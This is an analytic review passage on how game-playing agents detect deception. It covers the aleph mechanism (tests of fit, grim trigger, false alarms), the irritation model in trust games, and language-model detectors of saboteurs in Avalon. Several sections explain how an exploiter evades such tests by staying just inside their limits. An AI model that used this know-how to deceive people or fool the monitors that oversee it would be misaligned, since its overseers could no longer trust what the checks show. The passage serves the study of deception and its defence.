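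The gift account still protects the learner's security value if it records the learner's own payoffs, but a gift no longer has to be a mistake by the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the security value is 0, and cooperating risks 1. Against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, the learner must defect in the first round because its balance is 0, and it gains 2. It then has enough to risk cooperating in the second round, when tit-for-tat punishes the earlier defection and the balance falls to 1. From the third round on, both can cooperate, and the balance rises by 1 each round. But if both players follow the learner's rule, both balances stay at 0 and they defect forever.

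## Can an agent notice that it is being exploited, and what should it do then?

A cap on losses limits how much a learner can lose from a wrong model of its opponent, but it doesn't help the learner detect that the model is wrong. Bayes' rule favors the best explanation on a list even when all of them are bad. The deceived receiver in the ultimatum game kept comparing its three kinds of sender with one another and never checked whether any of them fitted the actual sender.

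Alon and colleagues add the missing check to their simulated players. They call it the ℵ-mechanism, after the Hebrew letter aleph, their label for opponents outside a player's model. They compare it to the way an ant colony could detect a parasite disguised as an ant. Even if the disguise fools the guards, they can notice that the newcomer eats and does no work, without knowing what it is.

### Two tests of fit

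After each round, the aleph mechanism applies two tests to every type of opponent on the player's list.

The first test asks whether the opponent's moves are typical of the type. One version compares frequencies. If a type makes a certain move with probability F, and the opponent has made that move in a share F′ of the rounds, the type passes when

|F′ − F| ≤ δ × F

holds for every move. The number δ sets the tolerance.

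This version is too strict for short games. A random sender in the ultimatum game picks each of 11 offers with probability 1/11. If δ is 0.1, each must make up between 8.2% and 10% of the offers made, which is impossible in a sequence of 12. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ vary with the round. Frequencies also reveal little about a type whose moves depend on earlier events, such as a threshold sender, who offers more after a refusal.

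For the ultimatum game, the test instead uses the file compression program gzip, which shortens a sequence more when it contains more repetition. The player simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type and compresses them, then compresses the real sequence. The type passes if the real compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios. With δ at 0.1, the test accepts the middle 80% of simulated ratios. Raising δ makes this version stricter but the frequency version looser. The measure is crude for 12 offers because gzip can find little repetition in so short a sequence.

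Compression measures how varied the offers are but not how generous they are, so a sender could switch irregularly between offers of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and still look random. The second test therefore checks the player's total reward. The player simulates games against each type and checks whether its real total so far lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. A sender who offered 0.5 every time would pass this test but fail the compression test.

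A type that fails either test stays off the list for the rest of the game. Alon and colleagues justify this by assuming that an opponent cannot change type during the game. While at least one type remains, the player keeps planning from its beliefs. When none remains, it switches to an off-model policy, which uses no beliefs about the opponent.

### Choosing the off-model policy

In a zero-sum game, the off-model policy is minimax play, which means choosing the move with the best worst-case payoff. This requires no model of the opponent, and any loss it prevents reduces the exploiter's winnings by the same amount.

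Minimax doesn't help the receiver choose a strategy in the ultimatum game, because its worst-case payoff is 0 whether it accepts every offer or refuses them all. For mixed-motive games, Alon and colleagues instead use grim trigger. Once the receiver has ruled out every type of opponent it considered, it refuses all further offers, and both players earn nothing for the rest of the game.

This policy also hurts the receiver, so it is useful mainly as a threat. Suppose a sender wants to offer 0.1 in all 12 rounds, and three such offers set off the alarm. The table compares the totals.

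| | Sender's total | Receiver's total |
|---|---|---|
| Sender offers 0.1, receiver accepts throughout | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Sender offers 0.1, receiver refuses everything after round 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Sender foresees the refusals and offers 0.4 throughout | 7.2 | 4.8 |

A sender who foresees the refusals does better by offering 0.4. If the sender doesn't foresee them, the result is the second row, where the receiver gets less than it would have by accepting the low offers. With these numbers, such a rule benefits the receiver on average only if it has more than a 20% chance of deterring the sender.

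The sender also has to believe the threat, but it has some reason to doubt it. After three low offers, the receiver could still collect 0.9 by accepting the other nine, so carrying out the threat would be against the receiver's interest. An automatic rule solves this problem because the receiver can't back out of the threat. The unbending strategies against extortion need the same kind of commitment.

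The simulations are designed so that the exploiter foresees and believes the threat. The DoM(1) sender knows how the aleph mechanism works, including its settings, and can calculate which offers would trigger it. An opponent outside the simulations might know none of this. No threat can improve the offers of a sender who really does choose at random.

### The defended ultimatum game

The DoM(1) senders that had deceived the earlier receiver then faced one with the aleph mechanism. They still pretended to be random, but they had to do it more convincingly, mixing in higher offers to keep the receiver's total within the expected range and varying their offers to avoid looking repetitive.

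With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%, though the senders still set off the alarm eventually. With δ raised to 0.3, the sender with a threshold of 0.1 set it off after six rounds, and the ratio was again lower than without the defence.

A lower ratio doesn't mean the receiver earned more. Suppose the sender earns 9 and the receiver 3 in an undefended game, while a defended game ends halfway with 3.8 for the sender and 2.2 for the receiver. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7, a drop of 42%, but the receiver earns over a quarter less.

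To see how the receiver itself fared, Alon and colleagues tried five values of δ with five values of ω. They compared its average reward per round against the deceivers with a "sucker payoff" of 0.1, and its average reward against a random sender with the expected 0.5.

| Sender | Benchmark | Receiver with the aleph mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| DoM(1), threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, and about 0.2 at a particularly good one |
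| DoM(1), threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when δ and ω are both 0.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | About 0.4 even at lenient settings, and much less at strict ones |

The sucker payoff is a low baseline, because the undefended receiver already earned roughly 0.15 to 0.30 a round by the earlier estimate. A reward of 0.2 is double the sucker payoff of 0.1, but it may be little or no improvement on playing undefended. Alon and colleagues also report that some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with the undefended game.

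The sender with a threshold of 0.5 is the hardest to bargain with because it can concede so little. It values only what it keeps above 0.5, but it has to give away about half the money to imitate a random sender convincingly. At most settings, it would rather set off the alarm than continue the imitation. Its own reward drops sharply too, which Alon and colleagues count as successful deterrence, but the receiver would have been better off with the sucker payoff.

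It is unclear how many simulations were run for each setting, because the article's text gives 50 and the caption of the reward figure gives 20. Small differences in the results are less reliable if the number was 20. If the true chance of an alarm is 50%, the standard error of an estimate is about 7 percentage points with 50 runs and about 11 with 20.

The article is also inconsistent about ω. In the algorithm, a larger ω narrows the accepted range of rewards, but part of the text describes a small ω as the strict setting. The best result against the sender with the lower threshold came with a small ω, so readers can't tell whether the receiver was strict or lenient about its reward.

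An earlier version, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), has the same mismatch between 50 and 20 runs but different results. Its receiver averaged between almost nothing and almost 0.5 a round against the deceivers, depending on the settings. The earlier version attributes the ending of the games with δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3 to the compression test, while the later one attributes it to the reward test. The size of the benefit may depend on details of how the tests are programmed. The earlier version describes the outcome as "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)", which fits the evidence well.

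### The defended row and column game

In the zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues gave the aleph mechanism to the DoM(1) row player. This player had been bluffing and losing 2 a round, because a DoM(2) column player saw through the bluff and chose right.

The players see no payoffs until the end, so only the first test can work here. The row player expects a DoM(0) opponent who has fallen for the bluff to make almost the same move every time, so the frequency version of the test is suitable. A column player who keeps choosing right soon fails this test. The row player then stops attributing these choices to random errors and switches to minimax.

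In G1, the worst payoff in the top row is 0 and the worst in the bottom row is −2, so a minimax player plays top, as an honest player would. The column player replies with middle, and both players earn 0 a round from then on.

The defence has fewer drawbacks here than in the ultimatum game, because the row player recovers 2 points a round by abandoning its bluff, without having to frighten its opponent or destroy shared gains. But there is no limit on what it can lose before the alarm goes off, unlike a player who risks only an opponent's earlier gifts. The target of 0 is also modest, since an informed row player can secure an average of 1 a round.

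### False alarms

The aleph mechanism reacts to anything unfamiliar, including an unusual run of moves by an honest opponent. Alon and colleagues, who describe the mechanism as overly aggressive, measured how often a receiver wrongly broke off with a truly random sender. The probability stayed below 50% with δ and ω both at 0.1, but came close to 100% at strict settings.

The design makes many false alarms unavoidable. With ω at 0.3, the reward test accepts only the middle 40% of simulated totals. If the receiver takes every offer, the accepted range after one round is typically 0.3 to 0.7, so the test immediately rules out the random type after 6 of the 11 opening offers a random sender might make. A low opening offer might leave the threshold senders on the list, but later random offers would soon rule them out too.

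Permanent exclusion makes this worse, because every round is another chance to fail and an excluded type can never return. If the percentiles stay fixed, even an honest random sender will eventually fall outside the range if the game is long enough. Better statistics could help, such as the confidence intervals used by the poker agent in the last section, which held over the whole match and kept the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

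The reward test also triggers when the player earns more than expected. This is reasonable because an unexpectedly generous opponent also doesn't fit the player's model and may be preparing a trap. But a receiver that stops cooperating because of good luck harms itself for no clear reason. Alon and colleagues note that the test could react only to low rewards.

False alarms matter more when deceivers are rare. Suppose the alarm catches every deceiver and also goes off for 40% of random senders. If one sender in ten is a deceiver, about 78% of all alarms are false. In the journal version, the defence lowers the receiver's reward against a random sender by about 0.1 a round, even at lenient settings, and raises the sucker payoff against the deceiver with the lower threshold by at most about 0.1. If these were the only two kinds of sender, at least half of them would have to be deceivers for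 the gains to offset the losses.

An opponent may also look strange because the player started with the wrong probabilities, because people make mistakes, or because the opponent reasons less deeply than any type on the list. Alon and colleagues suggest adding all lower levels of reasoning to the list and replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each type fits. Neither change has been tested yet.

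They also connect false alarms with paranoia. Earlier work had explained paranoid behaviour in these models as the result of reasoning too much about other people's intentions. An oversensitive alarm could produce similar behaviour in a player who reasons very little about others and finds them unpredictable.

No setting of δ and ω worked best against every opponent. The best values for the deceiver with the lower threshold differed from those for the other deceiver and for a random sender. The player can adjust the settings by simulating the types it knows and estimating how many false alarms to expect. It can't measure how many deceivers it would miss, because it has no model of them to simulate.

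### Staying just inside the limits

An exploiter who knows the tests can keep its behavior within their limits. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

The limits still cost the exploiter something. Twelve offers from a random sender add up to 6 on average. A rough calculation shows what a sender must give away to stay just above the lower reward limit for the whole game, if the receiver accepts everything:

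| ω | Receiver's total | Sender's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

In both cases the sender still does better than an honest random sender, but the receiver gets far more than the 1.2 it would collect from offers of 0.1. The simulated receivers did much worse than the figures in this table, because their opponents didn't stay within the limits until the end.

Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver must eventually deviate from the type of player it is imitating in order to profit, because the victim is already making the best reply to that type. The argument holds when the two players agree about the payoffs, but it can fail when the exploiter has private information.

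Their zero-sum game contains an example. Once a bluff in G1 has moved the column player to left, both rows give the row player 4, so the bluffer can play bottom for the rest of the game, as an honest player would in G2. The bluffer's moves then look completely typical, and the column player can't use the reward test because its payoffs are hidden. If it could see them, its first loss would expose the bluff. The simulation tested the aleph mechanism only as a defence for the row player, so it doesn't show how a column player could protect itself.

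A good disguise sometimes leaves its own trace. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) analyses a predator that approaches its prey under cover of natural forest noise, while the prey listens and decides whether to stay alert. Without a predator, the noise at each moment is independent of the noise before it. In equilibrium, a hidden predator makes streaks in the noise more likely to continue the longer they have lasted.

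A test that only counts how often noise occurs would miss this pattern. But the prey in this model knows that predators exist and what one would try to do, so it can look for the specific signs of a well-planned approach. The aleph mechanism can only detect that something doesn't fit.

### Irritation and repair

People also stop cooperating when a partner disappoints them, but the partner can usually win them back. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) represents this as irritation. Alon and colleagues call this model the forerunner of the aleph mechanism.

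The data came from 93 pairs of people who played ten rounds of the trust game described earlier, in which an investor chooses how much to send and a trustee chooses how much of the tripled amount to return. All the investors and 38 of the trustees were healthy volunteers. The other 55 trustees had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder.

In the model, each player has an irritation level v between 0 and 1, and chooses its moves according to

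(1 − v) × calm policy + v × irritated policy

An irritated player doesn't plan ahead, has no concern for fairness and ignores everything it has learned about its partner, so the irritated policy is also an off-model policy. The irritation level starts at 0, rises by a fixed step when the partner does worse than expected, and falls by the same step when the partner does better. The step is larger for more irritable players. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, a later study of adolescents, uses the same rule and sets the irritated player's depth of mentalising to −1.

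Two simulated games show why the partner's awareness matters. In both, Hula and colleagues forced the trustee to make a poor repayment in round 2. This raised the investor's irritation to 0.5, and the investor then sent less.

| | Trustee knows that investors can become irritated | Trustee doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee's reaction | Repays more than the investor expects | Makes no attempt at repair |
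| Investor's irritation | Falls again | Rises to 1 |
| Rest of the game | Cooperation continues until near the end | Investments stay low, and both players miss most of the possible gains |

The investor used the same threat in both games, and it preserved cooperation when the partner understood it but destroyed cooperation when the partner didn't, as in the ultimatum example above.

The model also fits the way some real games broke down. One investor sent nothing in rounds 4 and 7, after poor repayments in rounds 3 and 6. An earlier model without irritation predicted these refusals in 11% and 13.5% of its simulated runs. The full model predicted them in 43% and 53%, though it also included a new measure of the investor's risk aversion.

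Hula and colleagues then looked for trustees who were likely to provoke a breakdown because, according to the model, they either had no concern for fairness or were unaware that investors could become irritated. These made up 60% of the trustees with borderline personality disorder and 29% of the others. In both groups, investors paired with these trustees behaved differently from investors paired with the rest.

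This evidence is limited because the model uses seven parameters to explain ten choices per person, and Hula and colleagues defined the risky group after examining the data. They also inferred irritation from people's choices rather than measuring emotions. The experiment didn't compare how irritable and calm people fared against a skilled exploiter, so it doesn't show that irritation protects people from exploitation.

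Still, irritation might work as a warning even when a partner starts out generous. In the model, the irritation level can't fall below 0, so a partner can't build up credit for later by being kind at first. Early kindness also raises the investor's expectations, which makes a sudden cut more irritating. The trust-game adversary trained on people's choices earned well by repaying generously and then cutting its repayments. But its participants had only ten rounds, and a warning that comes only after several disappointments leaves little time to respond.

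### How harsh should the response be?

Unlike grim trigger, irritation can fade, which reduces the loss from a false alarm. A receiver that wrongly applies grim trigger to a random sender after round 6 gives up 3 units on average. If it instead refused two offers and then returned to normal, it would give up only 1.

But a mild response may not deter exploitation. Suppose a sender can again make three offers of 0.1 before the receiver reacts, and its alternative is to offer 0.4 every time. If the receiver refuses one offer and then forgives, the sender still gains by exploiting it, earning 2.7 over four rounds instead of the 2.4 it would earn from steady offers. If the receiver refuses two, the sender earns 2.7 over five rounds, when steady offers would have earned it 3. Two refusals are therefore enough, as long as the receiver detects the low offers this quickly each time.

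The earlier version of the aleph article mentions tit-for-tat as an alternative to grim trigger, but the simulations use only grim trigger. Alon and colleagues suggest that players who can talk to each other might need only a warning. Someone who had been sending low offers by mistake could then correct them before either side lost much. But an exploiter could also learn from the warning roughly where the limits are, which would make the next attempt at evasion easier.

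### Learning a better model

An agent whose model has failed could also try to replace it, either by experimenting to find out how the opponent responds or by reasoning one level deeper. Alon and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents learn from experience how to respond to opponents that reason more deeply. Those agents could not tell when an opponent had begun reasoning too deeply for their current model, and an alarm could provide that warning.

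This would make a false alarm more useful, because the agent would spend time learning about an honest partner instead of abandoning it. But each extra level of reasoning takes much more computation, and an opponent who can also reason more deeply may start an arms race. Learning also exposes the agent to exploitation again, since an exploiter who anticipates the search for a new model can choose what the agent finds. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon's summary of the wider project, outlines plans for agents that adjust their depth of reasoning to the opponent and the situation, partly to avoid seeing intentions where there are none.

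Modelling other minds is a limited defence, even when the model can include deceivers. Piazza and Behzadan, in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, use such modelling to protect a cooperative team from members who send harmful messages. Later work by the same researchers with Stefan Sarkadi, as Alon and colleagues summarise it, found that how well such defences work depends on the setting in which agents communicate. Deceivers do especially well when their victims keep playing the same way, have biases in how they learn, or behave irrationally. The aleph mechanism doesn't remove these weaknesses, because its tests and response are predictable.

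### Tests by other groups

No other research group appears to have published a test of the aleph mechanism, and Alon's summary adds no new results. In *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Piazza (2026) develops a broader framework for describing, detecting and reducing deception among both learning agents and agents that follow fixed rules.

A different approach trains a detector on examples of deceit. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,000 statements from 250 games of a version of Avalon, in which two of the five players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions. Language models wrote most of the statements. Labels on 4,000 of them record which of 37 tactics the speaker was using, such as cherry-picking, deflection or an outright lie. The other 1,000 come from an investigator who has to identify the saboteurs. The investigator's written reasoning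 covers what each player believes and, for strong suspects, what that player wants the investigator to believe.

Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on this material. In 25 games not used for training, their best detector did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games between people, every trained version did better than the untrained model on a measure that combines missed saboteurs and false accusations.

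This detector has an easier task than a player with the aleph mechanism in one respect, because the number of deceivers is fixed at two and it only has to identify them. It can also learn to recognise common tricks, whereas the aleph mechanism detects only that behaviour is unusual. But Alon and colleagues warn that detectors trained on labelled examples are vulnerable to an opponent who knows how to avoid detection. The saboteurs in Avalon followed assigned tactics or played normally, and none had practised against the detector. In Go, defences that stopped recorded attacks often failed once researchers trained a new attacker against them.
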